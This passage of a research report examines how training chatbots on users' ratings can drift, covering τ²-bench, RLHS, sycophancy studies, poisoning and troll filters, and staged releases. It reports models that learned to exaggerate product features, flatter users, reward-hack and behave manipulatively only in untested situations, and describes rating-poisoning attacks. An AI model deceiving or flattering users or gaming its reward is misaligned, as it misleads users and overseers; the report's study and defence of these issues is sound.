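Kongsilp's other test setting, τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), simulates customer service. The model changes bookings and orders under written rules, and the final state of a database determines whether it succeeded. The customer, also played by Gemini, sees the conversation but not the database. Models trained for 30 days on airline and retail tasks, and the strict interpreter chose their lessons.

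The interpreter read these customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Customers sincerely thanked the model after it used the wrong payment method or broke a rule. Simulated customers in Williams and colleagues' study likewise believed a false booking confirmation, but in this case nobody had trained the model to deceive them.

The share of failures among the lessons depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on how customers react. If it succeeds on a fraction *s* of tasks, and customers approve of a fraction *a* of successes and *b* of failures, that share is

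$$\frac{(1-s)\,b}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}$$

Approval is least reliable on the tasks where the model most needs correction. Before training, the interpreter found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, but the larger model completed only about 11% of retail tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, its 110 successes would bring 55 approvals and its 890 failures would bring 53, so about half of the approvals it learned from would follow failed tasks. If it completed 90% of the tasks and customers approved at the same rates, only about 1% of approvals would follow failed tasks.

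On airline tasks, customers approved of 6% of successes and 30% of failures. One likely reason is that some airline requests should be refused, and customers rarely approve of a refusal. If a model succeeded on 25% of tasks and learned from the attempts customers approved of, 94% of those attempts would be failures.

After 30 days, training on customers' reactions had lowered the larger model's success rate over all exam tasks from 23% to 4%. Training on the true outcome lowered it to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes to learn from were airline tasks and the model became worse at everything else. With three lives in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference is much clearer on airline tasks, where models trained on the true outcome ended at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions averaged 2%.

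These experiments don't isolate the effect of seeing the outcome, because the two settings differ in many other ways. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop shoppers, and the instructions for building the strict interpreter included an example almost identical to the case of giving up that the lenient one had misjudged. In WebShop, the model got a second try at failed tasks under every judge except the true outcome, which may account for part of the gap. All the users were simulated, and a larger model might judge its own work better. Kongsilp is the only author, but the code and data are public, so others can check the results.

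### Ratings before and after the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested more directly how seeing the outcome affects users' ratings, using 200 real people. Participants had to choose a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They couldn't see the products' features, so they asked a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

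Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given right after a conversation. The other half used one trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. Another AI model supplied the ratings for both chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
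| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

A company with only the first set of ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Training on immediate ratings had taught one to exaggerate, for example by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. For that chatbot, the first ratings weren't significantly related to how well the purchase served the buyer. The participants weren't spending their own money and chose among prepared questions, and the chatbots used a small, older Llama model. But the same people lowered their ratings after seeing the result, so the drop was due to what they learned.

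A similar pattern appears among real users of Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* reports that some people sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, and many regretted it, often immediately. These conversations received far fewer thumbs-ups than average, while conversations in which people had acted on a false belief, usually without regret, received more than average. Both situations were very rare. People who sent messages could see how the other person reacted, whereas a false belief can last a long time without an obvious test.

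### What a star or a thumb measures

Some ratings are unreliable even when users can see everything they need to judge the output. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues studied users' five-star ratings of product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. They asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles again, and the experts' average ratings had essentially no correlation with the users' (−0.05). One correctly translated listing for bean seeds averaged 1 star from users and 4.66 from the experts.

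Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that users may have been rating the picture, the product or their experience with eBay instead of the translation. Judging the translations was also hard, as the experts barely agreed with one another. Training a translation model with the star ratings as its reward had no effect on quality, and neither did training it with the ratings shuffled at random.

Shoppers' searches were more informative. A shopper who typed *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) and clicked on a result probably wanted that product. If the model had translated "lock" in its title as *cerradura*, her search showed that *candado* was the better word. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using words from the search, and its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, rose from 28.4 to 34.5. But training on eBay's old translations without any user feedback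 raised it to 34.4, because the model had never seen product titles before. The searches mainly helped the model use shoppers' own words, raising the match between titles and searches from 63% to 68%.

Feedback forms have since changed, but many still leave the user's meaning unclear. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a joint project between academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 products with AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback. Others hid the buttons until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Companies nearly always asked for complaints but asked for praise less often or in less detail, so the balance of positive and negative ratings depends partly on how the form is designed.

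The researchers also had 24 eBay employees assess a selection of products and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype form. When the screen showed both generated text and recommended items, people disagreed about whether a thumbs rating applied to the text, the items or the whole feature. Some of those asked to imagine a harmful answer looked for a way to report it instead of using the thumbs, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A company that trains only on thumbs ratings could therefore miss some of the most serious failures.

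Better design can fix some of this. Participants in a study by Frik and colleagues noticed the thumbs more easily below an answer than above it, and many understood from the label "Give feedback" that they could add details. But the study tested whether people understood the form, not whether their judgements were right. The thanks from Kongsilp's airline customers were sincere, so a clear form would still have recorded them.

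### When people like an answer that harms them

Someone who asks for personal advice may read the whole answer and still reward a bad one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

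Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. Those it endorsed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return. In the other two experiments, people imagined a conflict in which online readers had judged them wrong. Among those who read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsement.

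These experiments compared endorsement with open disapproval, so people may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been justified.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged the user. When 500 people tried all three, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. In a separate comparison, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's practical advice no higher than the neutral one's. This kind of approval reflects how a conversation felt, but training a reward model to predict it would mean also counting it as evidence of good advice.

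People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, by 2.3 standard deviations. A company could therefore learn more by asking users whether an answer was too agreeable than by asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although users who notice flattery may still prefer it.

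In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people. Other evidence is less clear. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the conditions it assigned people to. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but their loneliness may have led them to use it more.

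### Which uses suit learning from reactions

A user's reaction is a good guide for training if she can see the result, sees it before the company counts her reaction, and wants what is good for her. The table applies these tests to four common uses.

| Use | Can the user see the result? | How soon? | Does she want what is good for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Usually, apart from hidden bugs | Within seconds | Yes |
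| Customer service | Only in part, since records and rules are out of sight | Minutes to weeks | Usually, but she may also want something the rules forbid |
| Medical advice | Often not, since people recover or get worse for many reasons | Days to years | Yes, but reassurance is more pleasant than a warning |
| Companionship | She knows how she feels, but may miss the effect on her other relationships | Her mood at once, the rest over weeks or months | Not always |

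Code completion is the use where people can best tell if the model did well. Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a better signal than a star rating because she makes that decision as part of her work. The signal is less reliable for large changes that she can't fully check.

In customer service, the company often has information the customer lacks. The online shop's records show whether a refund went through and whether the rules allowed it, so the shop can check each case before it trains the assistant on a customer's thanks. The customer's reaction is still useful for things she can judge, such as whether the assistant was rude or made her repeat herself.

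Medical advice is harder to judge because often nobody records the outcome. If a chatbot recommends an unnecessary remedy for a sore throat, the patient will probably be better within a week and may credit the remedy. If it correctly sends someone to a doctor who finds nothing wrong, that person may think the chatbot wasted their time. None of these experiments measured ratings of medical advice, but *Who's in Charge?* lists health and wellness among the areas where conversations most often risked distorting people's beliefs or decisions. A company would need to have clinicians review the answers or find out what happened to the patients, and both take longer than collecting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

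When people use a chatbot for companionship, asking them to rate it later may not help. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so a later rating of that feeling would have been more misleading than an early one. A company would have to ask about the rest of people's lives, such as how satisfied they are with their friendships.

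A general chatbot handles all four uses, sometimes in the same conversation. If its developer trains one reward model on every thumbs-up, a programmer's approval of working code counts the same as a lonely person's approval of flattery. The developer can avoid this by sorting the feedback by use and leaving out uses where approval is a poor guide to whether the model did well.

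## Whether checks can prevent drift without losing the speed

Some checks screen the feedback before a company trains on it, and others test the resulting version. Screening mostly takes computing time and fits into a five-hour cycle. Testing a version on people takes days, but it can expose faults that nobody thought to screen for.

### Removing trolls and careless raters

In August 2022 Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) call it an agent that "continually learns", but they explain in a footnote that training happens in large batches and the model "is not updated online". They expected some users to behave as Tay's had, so they also studied how to learn from users when some of them are trolls.

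In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages using labels from about 20 simulated users. The classifier misclassified 4% of test messages when all the users were honest, and 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

Their best filter divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this for each part. If a user disagrees with the predictions too often, the filter discards all of that user's labels. It also discards individual labels from the remaining users that conflict with the predictions. This reduced the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% a perfect filter would have achieved. However, nearly half of the labels it discarded were correct. The filter could also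 discard feedback from a user whose opinions are unusual but sincere.

The filter failed against users whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe. The model made errors on 21% of messages with ordinary training and 28% with the filter. The filter could not detect the false labels because it had no correctly labelled examples of such messages. An attacker who plants a false claim on an obscure subject exploits a similar lack of correct examples. The researchers also left open whether errors would build up if the model learned from users repeatedly.

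Meta then applied a simpler filter to real ratings, discarding all feedback from any user who disagreed too often with the predictions. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from BlenderBot 3's users. It judged 80.7% of test messages correctly, and filtering out unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 judgements by paid workers reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2%. Paid workers had also labelled the test messages, which favoured the model trained on their judgements.

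The gain may have been small partly because there was less dishonest feedback to remove than the conversations suggested. About 30% of users were hostile or abusive, but much of their feedback seemed genuine. In hostile conversations, paid workers approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked, compared with 77% of those that had drawn no reaction.

This kind of filtering adds little time because the classifiers are small. But it needs several ratings from each person, so it can't judge a new account, and an attacker can behave well until he has a good record.

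### Limiting the influence of one account

A company can limit how much each user's ratings count, so that it doesn't have to judge who is honest. In the earlier example, a customer of the online shop sent 100 false ratings about late refunds, against 20 honest ones. If the shop accepts only one rating per account on each subject, his share of the ratings falls from 83% to about 5%. If he opens 100 accounts, it returns to 83%. The limit takes almost no time to apply, but how well it works depends on how hard it is to open an account.

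Taking the median of users' opinions is another way to limit one person's influence. Suppose four people value a feature of an answer at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fifth claims to value it at 10. The mean is 2.24, but the median is still 0.3.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can make some existing training methods almost arbitrarily bad. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. The paper also proves that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a theorem that a voting rule can be strategyproof only if one fixed voter decides everything or the choice is always between the same two options.

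Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes medians, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. This removes most of the incentive to lie, assuming a developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, such as making answers more formal without changing their length. But the method needs many comparisons from every rater. In their bound, if the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error from growing. That could suit a panel of paid annotators, but most chatbot users rate very few answers.

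Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, also limits how much one person can influence training. In its simplest form, removing one person's data can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 1, one account can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. Ten accounts acting together could make it about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely, which is hardly a limit. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a way to apply this guarantee to whole users instead of single ratings, but reports that training was inefficient on complex tasks.

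None of these limits controls whom the company asks. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) show in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that someone who assigns rating tasks can steer a model even if everyone answers honestly and does the same number of tasks. Suppose past answers show that Alice is strict about health and Bob about politics. Giving Alice the health questions and Bob the political ones will produce more "unsafe" ratings than the reverse.

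Tests of this used recorded judgements of chatbot safety. In the most extreme case, a model trained on neutral assignments flagged 16% of new conversations as unsafe, and one trained on steered assignments flagged 72%. The effect was much smaller in other tests, and in one its direction depended on which neutral assignments were used for comparison. In a separate test on road videos, fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past answers reduced the steering. At companies that choose which users see a request for feedback, the person who writes the rule for choosing them may have more influence than any user.

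### When filters for poisoned data work

Other filters examine the training examples and ignore who sent them. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when four such filters protect a simple classifier that updates after every example.

Rejecting examples with extreme values doesn't protect the classifier. An attacker can still bring it as close as he likes to his target, and each tenfold gain in precision takes only a fixed number of extra examples. Having someone else label the attacker's examples can stop him completely or hardly at all, depending on which examples he can submit. Two other filters reject examples that are unusual for their label, but they need clean data to define what is usual.

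The best of the four, called Slab, accepts an example *x* with label *y* only if

$$\big|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot(x - \mu_y)\big| \le \tau$$

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres of the clean positive and negative examples, μ_y is the centre for the example's own label, and τ sets the strictness. Suppose the centres are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference is (4, 0), and τ is 8. A positive example at (−1, 0) scores 4 × 3 = 12, which is above τ, so Slab rejects it as too much like a negative one. A positive example at (2, 5) has an unusual second value, but it scores 0 and passes because Slab checks only the direction that separates the two classes.

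In tests on four data sets, Slab often blocked attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. Stricter settings discarded so many clean examples that the classifier learned slowly.

Wang and colleagues also show that the same attack can do little damage on one task and severe damage on another. They consider an attacker who adds one false example for every ten clean ones, against a classifier that rejects only extreme values. If any clean example is enough to learn the whole rule, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples. If there are 10,000 separate things to learn and each example covers only one, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million. A chatbot is closer to the second case, which fits the success of Hillel and colleagues' narrow attack.

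These results cover logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model, and Slab's protection relies on clean starting data. In a loop that runs for months, users' normal behaviour changes. Unless the company updates its clean set, the filter will reject more and more honest feedback, but updating it from live data lets an attacker gradually shift what the filter accepts.

Defences for language models are newer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a gap in earlier research on protecting stored preference data from deliberate attacks, and proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversed preferences. A company that uses such a method still has to guess how many ratings an attacker could reverse.

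### Applying a lesson only where it fits

An honest correction can also cause drift if the model applies it too widely. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes splitting each message into separate points and sorting them by how they relate to the original request. A "Fix" is something every valid answer must satisfy, such as the kettle buyer's 30-day refund period. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Everything else is "Null", and the model does not learn from it.

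The method trains two small sets of added weights. The first learns the Fixes, which change the model's default answers. The second reads each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a refinement that suits the request. In real conversations, one model classed 19% of points as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. A company that trained on every complaint the same way would therefore often turn one person's wishes into everyone's default.

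After training on real conversations, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from about 65.9% to 69.7% on a test of following exact instructions. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same weights gave 67.6%. When the second set of weights never learned to leave good answers unchanged, the score fell to 57.6%, well below the starting score. On new requests from real users, the gain was only about one percentage point, which may be partly because only half of the real requests had drawn fully usable feedback, compared with 97% of those with simulated users.

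Sorting the feedback adds some computing to each update, but the method still used less computing in total than two common training methods. The main experiments didn't include hostile users. A troll's message that "your website says 45 days" also counts as a Fix, and the method would make 45 days the default unless something checked the claim against the shop's rules.

### Tests that don't depend on approval

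A test gives independent evidence only if training hasn't already optimised for the same thing. Han and colleagues would use their predictor of users' heart reactions as a release check only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy, instruction-following and safety. Used alone, it would have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye. Better tests use facts that users don't control, such as whether the code runs or whether a shop's records show a refund.

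Automated tests can run within a five-hour cycle, as Cursor's do, but they can miss gradual change. Suppose a company asks each version 1,000 questions and releases it if it scores no worse than the last one. Even if the two versions differ on only 5% of the questions, chance typically moves the gap between their scores by about 0.7 percentage points, so the company can't tell a real fall of 0.3 points from luck. A week of five-hour cycles contains about 34 updates, and 34 such falls add up to about 10 points.

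Comparing each new version with both the previous one and a fixed one from months ago would reveal gradual drift and take hardly any extra time. But it works only for behaviour that the test questions cover. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models passed public tests because those tests didn't include the situations in which the models misbehaved.

### Trial releases and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and tracks a chosen metric. If the metric gets worse, software automatically returns those users to the old version.

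The trial takes much longer than the other checks. If training takes five hours and the trial takes 48, the correction lag is at least 53 hours, plus the time needed to notice the fault and the wait for a run to start. The company must also decide what to do during the trial.

If it stops training until the trial ends, a new complaint waits 26.5 hours on average for the next run, so the lag is about 80 hours. If it keeps training every five hours, the lag is about 56 hours, but around ten versions are on trial at once, each built on one that hasn't passed yet. If the first of them has a fault, the others may well have inherited it.

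A 48-hour trial removes much of the advantage of a short cycle. Without the trial, updating every five hours delivers a correction about 12 times as fast as updating weekly, assuming training takes five hours in both cases. With the trial added to both schedules, it is only about twice as fast.

What the company gains in return depends on the fault.

| Fault | What a 48-hour trial would probably show | Would it stop the release? |
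|---|---|---|
| Composer's evasive questions | Fewer edits | Yes, if the drop is large and the company has set a limit on it |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Good ratings and frequent return visits | No, unless the company also measures flattery |
| Refunds granted on day 45 | Nothing, because such requests are rare | Probably not |
| A hidden bug like the one in Firecrawl | Programmers keep the code | No |
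| Emotional dependence | Users find the chatbot engaging | No |

A small trial can miss rare kinds of chat. The shop handles 4,000 chats a day, so a 48-hour trial on 1% of customers covers 80. If one chat in 500 concerns a late refund, there is an 85% chance that the trial includes none. A trial on half of the customers would include about eight, but it would also expose half of the customers to any fault.

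Rolling back a model restores the old weights but doesn't fix the reward or remove the bad version's conversations from the training data. The next run may therefore learn the same fault again, as probably would have happened with Composer's two reward hacks. If the fault developed gradually, the previous version also has most of it.

### Training on feedback or only reading it

Supporters of fast updating can accept these limits because, in their view, a filter, a cap, a set of tests and a short trial fail in different ways, so no single check has to catch everything. A model that stays unchanged for months also keeps its known faults. Meta's results offer some support. After training with a reward model built from users' ratings, paid judgements and safety data, BlenderBot 3x gave good answers 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original version. But Xu and colleagues trained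 it in batches, and adding users' filtered ratings to the paid judgements improved the reward model by only 0.4 points.

Other developers would use live feedback only to find faults. Employees would read complaints, confirm what went wrong, write a test for it and train the model on answers they had checked. An attacker would then have to convince a person instead of pressing a button many times. Ratings would also remain a useful measure, because training would not push the model to raise them.

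BlenderBot 3 is another example. Its safety filter, a separate program that blocks unsafe answers, had missed many problems in live conversations with users. The researchers retrained the filter on a sample of those conversations, which paid workers, rather than the users, had labelled as safe or unsafe. The filter's score on live conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, but its score on one older set of deliberately difficult messages fell from 86 to 79.

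This approach is slower and needs staff. Nobody could read the reactions to all of Cursor Tab's suggestions, and there is little reason to, since a programmer can judge each one at a glance. Reading is more practical for complaints about advice, which are fewer and harder to interpret. Ratings kept out of training can still influence the model if the company uses them to choose between versions.

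### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, but the Act sets no numerical limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in the article's requirements.

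High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new one. For systems that keep learning, the European Commission's *Article 43* page says a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

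The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of them. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15. Article 43 is in section 5, so it seems to keep its original date, but it will have little effect until the requirements it refers to apply. A code editor or a shop's support assistant would usually fall outside these rules.

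American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-based software to describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals and commit to releasing a version only if it misses no more tumours than the last.

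Both laws let a company update quickly within limits it set beforehand. This suits scheduled retraining towards a measurable goal but is a poor fit for a model that learns whatever its users reward, because the company would have to describe changes it can't yet foresee.
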